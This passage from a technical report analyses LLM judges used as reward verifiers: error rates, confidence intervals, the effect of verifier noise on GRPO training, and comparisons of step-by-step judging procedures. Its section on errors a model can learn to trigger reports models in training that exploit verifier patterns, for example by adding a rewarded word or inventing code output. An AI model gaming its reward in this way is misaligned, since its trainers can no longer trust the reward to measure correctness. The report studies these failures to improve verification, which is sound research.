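Replacing the question with the program removed 35 errors, 28 or 29 of which were false acceptances. The plain judge already recognized most right answers, including most of the rephrasings, but it also accepted more than a third of the wrong ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also find that model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, while answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting right ones.

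### How precise the figures are

With 273 pairs, some of the difference could be luck. The textbook confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but this is unreliable on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of different sizes and found that with 100 items, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For a share s of n items, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

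( s + z²/2n ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

F1 needs an extra step because it does not count correct rejections. If s is the share of correct acceptances among the remaining items, then F1 = 2s / (1 + s), so the ends of a Wilson interval for s can be converted into an interval for F1. These formulas give the following 95% intervals when applied to the reconstructed counts. For the verbal program, each error-rate interval covers both possible solutions.

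| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 61.3–72.3% | 50.8–66.2% | 4.3–13.7% | 47.4–63.4% |
| Yes-or-no prompt | 73.9–83.5% | 77.4–86.4% | 27.9–44.2% | 4.3–13.2% |
| Verbal program | 88.1–94.6% | 89.0–95.2% | 8.4–21.0% | 1.1–7.9% |

The false-acceptance intervals for the two prompts are well apart, so the program's advantage on that measure is unlikely to be due to chance. The false-rejection intervals overlap, and a difference of six or seven errors is too small to show that the program is better at recognizing right answers. The consistency intervals, roughly 73–83% for the yes-or-no prompt and 88–95% for the program, do not overlap.

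Separate intervals ignore that both prompts judged the same pairs. A paired comparison uses only the pairs where one prompt was right and the other wrong. The paper doesn't publish verdicts for individual pairs, but its counts limit how many such pairs there could be. If the yes-or-no prompt was wrong on every pair the program got wrong, the interval for the 12.8-point difference in accuracy is 8.9 to 16.8 points. If the two prompts had no errors in common, it is 6.6 to 19.0 points, so the interval is well above zero in either case.

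Repeated runs would make a paired comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, two models must differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to reach significance. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang and colleagues had five runs of each pair, so releasing the verdicts would let others do this calculation.

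The intervals may be too narrow, because many of the 273 pairs may come from the same question or document. Wang and colleagues don't report how many do. Related items carry less information than independent ones, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups.

### What differed between the two prompts

The yes-or-no prompt and the verbal program differ in three ingredients, and the experiment changes all of them at once.

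One possible explanation is that the program gives the judge room to reason. A model told to output TRUE or FALSE will normally write one word, so it has to settle the comparison before it writes anything, whereas the program has the judge write a dozen lines first. A plain question followed by "explain your reasoning, then answer" would also provide this room, without a procedure. The room might not help, since Zhang and colleagues found that a critique before the verdict often made judges less accurate, but it is the obvious alternative to crediting the procedure.

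The program also gives the judge criteria, such as a list of what to consider when comparing sentences (core facts, logical equivalence, key information), while the yes-or-no prompt leaves "semantically equivalent" undefined. This could matter a great deal for the 50 mixed-fact answers. If a response contains both the right fact and a wrong one, a judge could reasonably accept or reject it. The human labels count such responses as incorrect, but the yes-or-no prompt includes no such instruction. Adding one sentence, such as "a response that contains any false statement is incorrect", might have prevented many of the 46 false acceptances. The paper doesn't break down the errors by kind of pair, so readers can't tell how many were mixed-fact answers.

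The last ingredient is the ordered steps, which make the prompt a program. The test provides no separate evidence that these steps help. A later section describes an experiment that would separate the effects of the three ingredients.

A fourth possible difference is whether the judge saw the question. The program has a place for it, while the yes-or-no prompt, as printed, mentions only the prediction and the gold answer. If the judge saw the question only when following the program, part of the gain could come from that.

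The pass mark is also unknown. A high pass mark would reject partial matches and so reduce false acceptances, the kind of error that improved most. If the pass mark was chosen after looking at the 273 pairs, the results would overstate how well the program works on new data.

### What the choice of pairs does to the ranking

Wang and colleagues designed the set to test rephrasings, where they expected rules to fail, and subtle inaccuracies, where they expected plain prompting to fail. They state in the appendix that the experiment aims to prove that the program is more accurate and more reliable. A challenge set like this is a legitimate test of whether a method fixes known weaknesses, but it gives little evidence of how often those weaknesses matter in ordinary use.

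The rules' performance depends heavily on how many of the right answers are rephrasings. In this set, 58% are, and the rules accept almost none of those. If nine in ten right answers were exact matches, as might happen with short numerical answers in a fixed format, the rules would accept about 90% of right answers instead of 44%. If they still accepted only 8% of wrong answers, they would tell right from wrong about as well as the verbal program does on the original set, and they would need almost no computation.

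The plain judge's false-acceptance rate also depends on the mix of wrong answers. All 129 in the test were either subtle errors or mixed-fact answers. In real use, many wrong answers are obvious, and a yes-or-no prompt should reject most of those, so the judge's rate would probably be well below 36%. The program's rate would probably fall too, and the difference between them would shrink.

The test also used only one judge, one wording of the question and one program. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may need less guidance to detect a subtle error. The result supports using a program with a judge of similar strength on difficult free-form answers, but extending it to current models would require testing those models.

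### The verifier as a training reward

Wang and colleagues built the program to supply rewards in training . Let p be the chance that the model being trained gives a right response to a question. Let t be the verifier's true-acceptance rate, which is the same as its recall, and f its false-acceptance rate. A right response earns a reward of 1 with probability t, and a wrong one earns it with probability f. The expected reward is therefore

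p × t + (1 − p) × f = f + (t − f) × p.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the same expression, writing t as one minus the false-rejection rate. The first term, f, is the average reward the model would get if it were never right. The second term grows with p at a rate of t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. This index is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often.

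The training algorithm makes the gap even more important. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight and simply subtracted the average. Ignoring the small effect of a finite group, the expected result for a right response is

t − [f + (t − f)p] = (t − f)(1 − p),

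and for a wrong response it is

f − [f + (t − f)p] = −(t − f)p.

The separate f has cancelled out. Right responses are pushed up and wrong ones down, both in proportion to the gap.

The table applies this to the reconstructed counts. The last two columns are for a hypothetical hard question that the model answers correctly 20% of the time.

| Verifier | True-acceptance rate | False-acceptance rate | Gap | Average reward at p = 0.2 | Share of rewards that go to wrong responses |
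|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 41% |
| Yes-or-no prompt | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 61% |
| Verbal program | 0.97 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.83 | 0.30–0.31 | 35–36% |

With the yes-or-no prompt, the model would earn an average reward of 0.47 but be right only a fifth of the time, so most of the rewards would go to wrong responses. Training could still make the model more accurate, because a right response is much more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one.

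Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this gap does over a whole training run. They treat training as a competition between right and wrong kinds of response, in which a kind that earns more than the average becomes more common. When the algorithm only subtracts the average, their equation becomes

dp/dt = η (t − f) [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate and the t in dp/dt stands for time. (Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds another factor.) If the gap is positive, p rises toward 1. If it is zero, p has no tendency to move, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. A smaller positive gap slows learning without changing where it ends. By this equation, a model trained with the yes-or-no prompt would need about 1.5 times as many steps as one trained with the verbal program to reach the same accuracy,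 and a model trained with the rules about 2.3 times as many.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. As predicted, the direction of learning changed at a gap of zero. The kind of error also had some effect: Gupta and Joshi report that at a gap of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. This suggests that the gap slightly overstates how useful a lenient judge is for training.

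Slower learning can also lead to a permanent loss of accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noisy rewards lower the final accuracy when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, because the noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty. Wang and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so that result doesn't apply to their training. But their training was limited to about 16 hours on 16 H100 processors, and a model that learns more slowly will usually be behind when time runs out.

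### Errors a model can learn to trigger

These calculations assume that a verifier's errors are random, so that every wrong response has the same chance of acceptance. Real errors follow patterns. For example, the rules reject nearly every rephrasing and should accept every exact match. A model in training can discover such patterns, and then the error rates change.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding specific errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Random errors only delayed learning. False rejections triggered by a particular format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid the format and kept improving.

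False acceptances triggered by a pattern were more damaging. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. The false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, after which almost every response was rewarded and improvement stalled. In another, the checker accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to otherwise sensible solutions, and accuracy plateaued. When it was "python", they began writing code and inventing its output, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Accuracy could collapse even when the false-acceptance rate started very low, because the models only had to produce the trigger occasionally for training to make it common.

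The yes-or-no prompt accepted many answers with subtle errors or mixed facts, much like the checker that accepted near misses. If a model can learn to produce the kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts, the gap of 0.57 measured before training may not last. The verbal program is less vulnerable, but its 17 or 18 false acceptances may also include a pattern that a model could learn. The 273 pairs can't show whether this would happen, because they are fixed, while a model's answers change during training.

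### The training ablation

Wang and colleagues also compared the two prompts in training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, on 44,851 questions. Their full method adds another reward for describing the image accurately, so the relevant comparison is between two versions without that reward, one that took its reward from the verbal program and one that took it from a plain judge. The table also includes the starting model with the same response format but no reinforcement learning.

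| Benchmark | Before training | Plain judge | Verbal program | Program minus plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 68.3 | 78.4 | 79.7 | +1.3 |
| InfoVQA | 78.1 | 80.9 | 82.3 | +1.4 |
| HRBench | 66.5 | 69.7 | 70.1 | +0.4 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 17.1 | 27.3 | 30.3 | +3.0 |
| SlideVQA | 39.3 | 54.5 | 54.1 | −0.4 |
| DUDE | 37.7 | 38.9 | 42.5 | +3.6 |
| EMMA | 20.1 | 29.1 | 30.9 | +1.8 |
| MMMU | 49.9 | 52.3 | 55.3 | +3.0 |
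| MathVista | 65.7 | 72.1 | 74.4 | +2.3 |
| Average | 49.2 | 55.9 | 57.7 | +1.8 |

The verbal program beat the plain judge on eight of the nine benchmarks, and by 1.8 points on average over all nine. The plain judge was slightly ahead on SlideVQA, a benchmark of questions about slide presentations, although the paper's text describes it as consistently behind.

The plain judge still produced about four-fifths as much average improvement as the program, a modest difference for two verifiers nearly 13 points apart in accuracy. This fits what others have found. Gupta and Joshi describe a trained verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based one on a fixed test but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. They also cite an experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. The plain judge's accuracy was only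 79.1%, yet the model trained with it improved on all nine benchmarks. The accuracy figures come from different test sets, so the threshold from that experiment can't be applied to the plain judge.

The model trained with the plain judge scored lower than the original model without the special response format on DUDE (38.9 against 41.8) and MMMU (52.3 against 54.3). The model trained with the verbal program beat the original on all nine benchmarks.

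The paper reports one score per benchmark and no repeated training runs. All nine differences come from the same two trained models, so a lucky run could raise several scores together. The differences of 0.4 on HRBench and SlideVQA are too small to interpret. The average difference of 1.8 is more persuasive, but training both models again would test it better than adding nine more benchmarks.

The two rewards also differed in more than accuracy. The program gave graded scores, partly for format, while the plain judge gave only a yes or a no. The grading itself may have helped, and a model that learns to box its answers may also be easier to score on the benchmarks. The ablation has no version trained with rules, so the low gap of 0.37 remains an untested prediction about training.

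Wang and colleagues attribute the plain judge's lower scores to the model learning to exploit it, which they say made training less stable. They don't report how often this happened or when it began. Exploitation is plausible for a judge that accepts a third of difficult wrong answers, but random errors and slower learning would also lower the model's scores after a fixed amount of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend plotting the training reward alongside an independent measure of correctness. The reward would keep rising while correctness stalled or fell if the model was exploiting the judge, but both would rise if it was only learning more slowly.

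## Other comparisons of step-by-step procedures with simple prompts

In the 273-pair test, the verbal program combined room for the judge to reason, explicit criteria and ordered steps. Other studies vary these features one or two at a time. None uses Wang and colleagues' program, and most involve tasks other than comparing an answer with a gold answer. Their results can help identify which features are likely to matter, but not how much each contributed to the result of the 273-pair test.

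### Room to reason

*RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction following, tests this ingredient most directly. The judges decided whether responses met given requirements, either giving only a verdict or writing a rationale first. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right responses accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The paper reports the scores with reasoning and the gains over verdict-only judging, so we calculated the verdict-only column below by subtracting the gains from the scores.

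| Judge | Requirements per call | Verdict only | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | One | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen | Whole checklist | 60.9% | 69.9% |
| GPT | One | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT | Whole checklist | 63.4% | 70.4% |

Both columns use the same requirements, so the gain of about 7 to 9 points comes from reasoning. Checking one requirement per call also scored 7 to 12 points higher than checking the whole checklist at once. Rao and Callison-Burch found a much smaller difference later in 2026, when most comparisons with newer judges showed parity.

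Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained verifiers with and without reasoning. They fine-tuned Gemma models, small open models from Google, to check solutions without a gold answer. Their direct verifier answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" in one word, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes":

r = p(Yes | x, y),

where x is the problem and y the proposed solution. The reasoning verifier writes a critique v first, and its score is an average over K critiques:

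r = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | x, y, vₖ).

With K = 32, the reasoning verifier was substantially better at picking a correct solution from a set of candidates. One problem involved two streaming services that cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. The proposed solution did not account for the word "each" and gave a total of $8 instead of $16. A conventional verifier, which outputs only a number, scored this solution 0.999, and the reasoning verifier scored it 0.0015.

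The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because averaging many critiques also helps and the direct verifier has nothing to average. In the paper's examples, the critiques are also step-by-step checks that include the expected result of each step, which is already a simple procedure. The headline gains are also larger than the effect of reasoning. On college-level abstract algebra, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 37.9% of the problems unaided and 53.5% when the reasoning verifier chose among 32 attempts, but the conventional verifier reached 50%.

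Other studies found that reasoning sometimes helps less or makes verdicts worse. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examined individual verdicts and found that reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where the judge often has to check intermediate steps. On factual recall and concise question answering, judges with and without reasoning usually agreed. Reasoning sometimes made the verdict worse because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

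These findings may understate how much reasoning contributed to the verbal program's result, even though comparing a short answer with a gold answer resembles concise question answering. Every wrong answer in the 273 pairs contained a subtle error or mixed facts, which require checking, so reasoning probably helped more on that set than it would in ordinary use.

The strength of the judge also matters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how the stability of judges' verdicts changed when they gave no explanation. On easy comparisons, most judges became less stable, including many strong ones. On hard comparisons, Qwen3-30B degraded by 52%, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, remained stable or improved slightly. These results don't show whether the verdicts were right, because they measure only consistency.

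Small judges can benefit from reasoning if they have learned to do it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on RewardBench and found them clearly more accurate with their built-in thinking mode on. This seems to conflict with Zhang, Li and colleagues' 2026 finding that writing a critique before the verdict often made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct less accurate. One possible explanation is that Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length before answering, while the older model only followed an instruction to write a critique. Wang and colleagues' judge, Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B, belongs to the older family but is much larger than the 3-billion-parameter model, so neither result shows how much it gained from reasoning.

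### Stated criteria

Criteria and reasoning can partly replace each other. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges and found that reasoning added little once the prompt contained detailed criteria. The judges agreed closely with people only when given both a reference answer and a description of what each score meant. If the same is true of verbal programs, the effects of criteria and reasoning don't simply add up, and either one alone might have produced much of the improvement on the 273 pairs.

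Most research on criteria uses checklists. Cook and colleagues introduced TICK in *Ticking All the Boxes* (2024). In this method, a model writes two to eight yes-or-no questions for each task and then uses them to judge responses. Cook and colleagues found that generated checklists brought judges' ratings closer to human ratings. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues investigated when a judge needs a checklist.

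The baseline was stronger than a yes-or-no prompt because judges without a checklist still wrote their reasons before giving a verdict. Judges with a checklist marked each item yes, no or not applicable, then gave an overall verdict. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the criteria, although judges with a checklist answered its items instead of reasoning freely. GPT-4o wrote the checklists by six methods, one of which used TICK's prompt without its worked examples. The eight judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and each judged every item ten times.

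On LLMBar, where the judge chooses the better of two responses, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B each did worst with one of the six kinds of checklist. On InFoBench, where the judge rates a response from 1 to 5, the best and worst options in the published results were both checklist methods for every judge. (The results list the same method as best and worst for Gemma 2 27B, so one of those entries must be wrong.) A badly chosen checklist could therefore give worse results than no checklist.

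The human labels may explain part of this difference. Annotators agreed on more than 90% of the LLMBar pairs, but the correlation between the experts' ratings on InFoBench was 0.353 for the easy tasks and 0.519 for the hard ones. A judge can't match ratings closely when the raters disagree. Furuhashi and colleagues also classified 43 of InFoBench's 50 tasks as open-ended, meaning that good responses can differ widely. Most of the questions they sampled from LLMBar were open-ended too, but LLMBar is still the better guide to judging correctness.

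A follow-up experiment used a checklist only when the judge's ten verdicts disagreed. On LLMBar, this produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, including all six for GPT-4o. On InFoBench, it produced none. The approach could save effort, since many items need no checklist, but it misses any error that the judge makes in all ten runs, because unanimous verdicts never trigger the checklist.

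Extra detail does not always help, even when it looks sensible. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, some checklists reduced agreement with people on LLMBar. When the researchers removed single items from these checklists, agreement improved for 42% of the items, usually by a small amount. Yet on reading the most harmful items from both benchmarks, they considered more than 85% of them reasonable. Either the judge applied those items badly or the people who supplied the labels had not used them.

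In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (July 2026), Kwok and colleagues tested criteria on longer and harder material. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the records of two attempts at a Terminal-Bench task, one successful and one failed, and scored each. It was counted as right if it gave the successful attempt the higher score. The researchers split correctness into three criteria: whether the agent met all the requirements, whether the final output matched the expected format, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure.

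The researchers also tested two changes to the scoring. A conventional judge reports its most likely score, but their verifier calculates the expected score,

s = Σ p(v) φ(v),

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to score token v and φ(v) is the number the token stands for. They varied the number of tokens in this sum and the number of repeated evaluations.

| Change | Before | After |
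|---|---|---|
| Three criteria instead of any single one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |
| Twenty score tokens instead of one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Sixteen evaluations instead of one | 74.7% | 77.5% |

Splitting the criteria added two to three points, about as much as repeating the evaluation. Some of this gain may be due to repetition, because three criteria produce three scores to average. Asking about one criterion three times would be a fairer baseline. The comparisons also used only 200 attempts, so a difference of two points could easily be due to chance.

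Finer scores made it easier to rank one pair of attempts, which was evaluated 100 times with each scoring method. A judge that gave whole scores from 1 to 5 ranked the successful attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. With expected scores on the same scale, the verifier ranked the successful attempt higher 69 times and lower 31 times. With twenty levels, it was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. If a tie counts as half a correct ranking, the three results are 56, 69 and 77. Finer scores are useful for choosing between candidates, but a verifier that has to accept or reject a single answer still needs a pass mark.

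### Ordered steps

In an early test of a procedure with ordered steps, *E&V* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 execute human-written pseudocode for tracing a Linux kernel crash back to the function responsible. This found an acceptable function for 28.2% of 170 bugs. Accuracy rose to 81.2% when ordinary software checked each execution and made the model repeat any that failed. The software checked for unknown categories, missing fields and contradictions, such as a variable that did not occur in the line of code the model cited.

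The standard for an "acceptable" answer was generous. Only 64 of the 138 successes named the function that the developers later repaired. The others named a function that called it directly or was related to it, for example by being in the same file. Hao and colleagues describe direct prompts in prose as unstable and error-prone but report no score for one. Their experiment is therefore evidence for checking and repeating the execution, but it can't show that the pseudocode was better than a simple prompt.

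#### ProgCo

*ProgCo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares a procedure with simpler checks. In its method, a model verifies and corrects its own answers without a gold answer. The model first receives only the task, so that the response can't bias the checks, and writes a verification program in Python-like pseudocode. The same model then receives the program and the response, and executes the program step by step in its own output.

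Because no interpreter runs the program, it can call functions that nobody has defined. For a request to write a letter in lower case, the program in the paper calls Python's `response.islower()` and also `is_structured_as_letter(response)`, which does not exist in Python. Another calls `is_english(response)`. The model infers from each function's name what it should check and supplies the result itself.

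For mathematics, the program works backward from the answer. In one problem, a book cost $19.50 after a 25% discount, and the task is to find the original price. The program takes the proposed price, subtracts 25% and compares the result with $19.50. An answer of $26 passes, because 26 − 6.50 = 19.50. A model that wrongly added 25% to the sale price would answer $24.38, which the program would reject because subtracting 25% gives about $18.28.

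When a response fails, the model revises it. On IFEval, it revises directly from the feedback. In mathematics, it drafts a new answer, compares this with the old one, turns the differences into hints and solves the problem again. It also revises the verification program, in case the program was wrong.

The models were GPT-3.5 (the June 2023 version), GPT-4o (August 2024) and Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-3.5, Song and colleagues measured how well each method detected wrong responses. Recall here is therefore the share of wrong responses that a method catches, whereas this report earlier defined it for right responses. The pseudo-program had the highest recall and F1, ahead of a checklist and a free reasoning check, and access to Python improved both scores further.

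Most of their other results are scores after correction, and the table gives scores after up to three rounds of correction. The free reasoning check is Self-Refine, in which the model examines its own answer and suggests improvements. The checklist method follows TICK. The IFEval score is the share of prompts for which the response follows every instruction.

| Model | Benchmark | Initial | Free reasoning check | Checklist | ProgCo |
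|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | IFEval | 58.2 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | MATH | 36.2 | 38.0 | 35.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o | IFEval | 83.0 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 95.1 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | MATH | 77.2 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 73.8 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 85.8 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
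| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 46.8 | 43.4 | 47.4 | 50.6 |

ProgCo has the highest score in every row, but some margins are small. GPT-4o's gain on GSM8K is about nine problems out of 1,319, and its gain on MATH is 14 out of 500.

These scores combine verification with correction. Let a be the initial accuracy, d the share of wrong answers that the verifier flags, and e the share of right answers that it flags. Let r be the share of flagged wrong answers that the model repairs, and b the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. Then

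change in accuracy = (1 − a) × d × r − a × e × b.

Only d and e describe the verifier. The paper's text doesn't include their values, but they can be estimated from a GPT-3.5 ablation whose scores match those for GSM8K. The full method gained 7.28 points, with r = 47.75% and b = 15.42%. A version without the comparison and the fresh solution gained only 2.58 points, with r = 43.88% and b = 35.18%. If both versions flagged the same answers, the two equations give d ≈ 0.92 and e ≈ 0.26.

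At these estimated rates, the verifier would flag about 41% of all answers, which agrees with the average of 0.41 corrections per answer that Song and colleagues report when they allowed at most one. The pseudo-program therefore accepted only about 8% of the wrong answers but rejected about a quarter of the right ones. The yes-or-no judge in the 273-pair test did the opposite, rejecting few right answers and accepting many wrong ones.

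Much of the gain in mathematics came from careful revision, since the simpler version in the ablation lost 4.7 of the 7.28 points. IFEval is a better test of the verification methods because ProgCo used ordinary revision there. ProgCo scored higher than the checklist by 3.5 points with GPT-3.5, 2.0 with GPT-4o and 2.8 with Llama.

In another variant, the model could pass complex numerical operations to a real Python interpreter. GPT-4o's score rose from 87.8 to 91.31 on IFEval and from 80.0 to 81.2 on MATH. GPT-3.5's score rose from 62.0 to 64.14 on IFEval, although the main results give its score without Python as 63.03, and from 44.2 to 44.6 on MATH. The gains were small, but for GPT-4o on IFEval, adding Python helped more than switching from a checklist to a pseudo-program. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to more precise feedback on constraints such as word counts and keywords.

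Voting over repeated answers, a simpler way of using extra computation, worked about as well as ProgCo in mathematics. When GPT-3.5 answered each GSM8K question ten times and took the most common answer, it scored 84.46%, the same as ProgCo with up to five rounds. On MATH, voting scored 44.2% and ProgCo scored 44.4%. Voting doesn't work for IFEval because each response is a different text, so the case for a written procedure is stronger there.

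Of these comparisons, the one between ProgCo and the checklist comes closest to testing ordered steps, since both methods state criteria and give the model room to apply them. In mathematics, however, the program also introduces the strategy of working backward. A plain prompt could request this in one sentence, but Song and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

#### HoarePrompt

*HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompts that asked a judge to decide, without running a program, whether it met a written specification. The prompts were a plain question, the same question with an instruction to think step by step, and an ordered procedure.

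The procedure borrows from Hoare logic, which describes a piece of code by what is true before it runs and what is true afterward. The judge first describes the valid inputs. Ordinary software then goes through the program and has the judge describe, in prose, the possible values of the variables after each part. For example, after a line that returns early if a list is empty, the judge would write that the list is not empty. For a loop, the judge describes the first three passes and then generalizes. The software inserts the main descriptions into the program as comments, and the judge gives a verdict on the annotated version.

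The test set had 645 solutions to problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and 322 of the solutions were wrong. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Plain question | Think step by step | Procedure, each loop in one step | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.1% | 54.3% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.3% | 56.0% | 57.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 59.3% | 61.5% | 62.9% |

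The instruction to think step by step added 0.7 to 2.2 points, and the full procedure added another 3.4 to 5.6. The instruction alone mainly made the judges accept more programs. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 38% of right programs and 23% of wrong ones when it answered the plain question, and 71% and 53% when it thought step by step. With the full procedure it accepted 67% and 41%, so its gain over the step-by-step prompt came from fewer false acceptances, as the verbal program's gain mostly did in the 273-pair test. The two smaller judges instead gained by accepting more right programs, about 14 and 16 points more than with the step-by-step prompt, though they also accepted about 7 and 4 points more of the wrong ones.

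All of these judges still performed poorly. Bouras and colleagues emphasize that the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between verdicts and labels, improved by an average of 62% over the step-by-step prompt. For Qwen2.5-72B, it rose only from 0.193 to 0.259. In their opening example, a short function with one wrongly indented line, the descriptions raised the same model's success in finding the bug from 35% to 85%, but the average benefit over the test set was much smaller.

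The alternative, having models write tests and then running them, accepted only about 5% of the correct programs, apparently because the models often wrote the wrong expected outputs.

HoarePrompt compares ordered steps with a simple instruction to reason step by step, but the ordered steps also use more computation, so either could explain any difference in results. The full procedure used roughly 60 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) as the step-by-step prompt, and the version that handled each loop in one step used about seven times as many. A fair control would run the step-by-step prompt repeatedly and combine the verdicts. HoarePrompt's order is also more reliable than a verbal program's, because software makes each call in turn and the judge can't skip one.

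### Judges that already reason

Many current models reason before they answer, even when the prompt asks only for a yes or no. For these models, a written procedure can improve on a yes-or-no prompt only through the criteria it sets or the order of its steps.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models on tasks that included classifying 600 question-answer pairs as accurate or inaccurate. Changes to the judge's design rarely affected accuracy, but detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Switching to another model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points.

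If a judge becomes stricter and its accuracy stays the same, it accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gap between its true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates also stays the same, so by Rad and colleagues' equation a model trained on its verdicts would learn just as fast as before. The verbal program, by contrast, widened the gap for Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B.

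A stricter judge can still be useful even if the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is the same as a lenient judge's. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 95% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, and a strict judge accepts 80% and 10%. Both have an accuracy of 85% on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On 200 responses to hard questions, of which 20 are right, the lenient judge accepts 19 right responses and 45 wrong ones, a precision of 30%. The strict judge accepts 16 right and 18 wrong, a precision of 47%. The strict judge is therefore better for selecting an answer, unless it is important not to discard right answers.

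Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared prompts by level of detail, and a detailed prompt doesn't necessarily give steps to follow in order. Their results make it less likely that a verbal program would improve a current model's accuracy by the 13 points that Wang and colleagues measured, but they don't rule out a benefit on answers as difficult as those in the 273 pairs.

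## Whether the model carries out the steps it is given

A verbal program gives the model the whole procedure as text. Unlike in HoarePrompt, no software forces the model to carry out every step, keep to the order, or base its verdict on what it has written.

### Accuracy on longer procedures

The most detailed study of this problem uses arithmetic, where every step has one right result. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models a written procedure and two input numbers, S1 and S2. Each step computes a new value from two earlier ones. With the inputs 8 and 7, one of the five-step procedures runs like this:

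| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 15 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 8 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 4 | S6 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 + S5 | 8 |

Panda and colleagues varied the length of the procedures from 5 to 95 steps. They also varied how far back a step's inputs could come from, ranging from the previous value to values seven steps earlier. The benchmark has 55,000 examples, and each model answered each example once at a temperature of 0. The step-by-step figures below come from the ten models that showed their work in at least half of their outputs.

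| Measure | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer, average of all models | 63% | 20% |
| Share of steps completed before the first error | 88.8% | 28.4% |
| First errors that came from losing track of values or steps | 22.5% | 36.3% |
| Wrong answers with no readable final answer | 28.8% | 43.1% |

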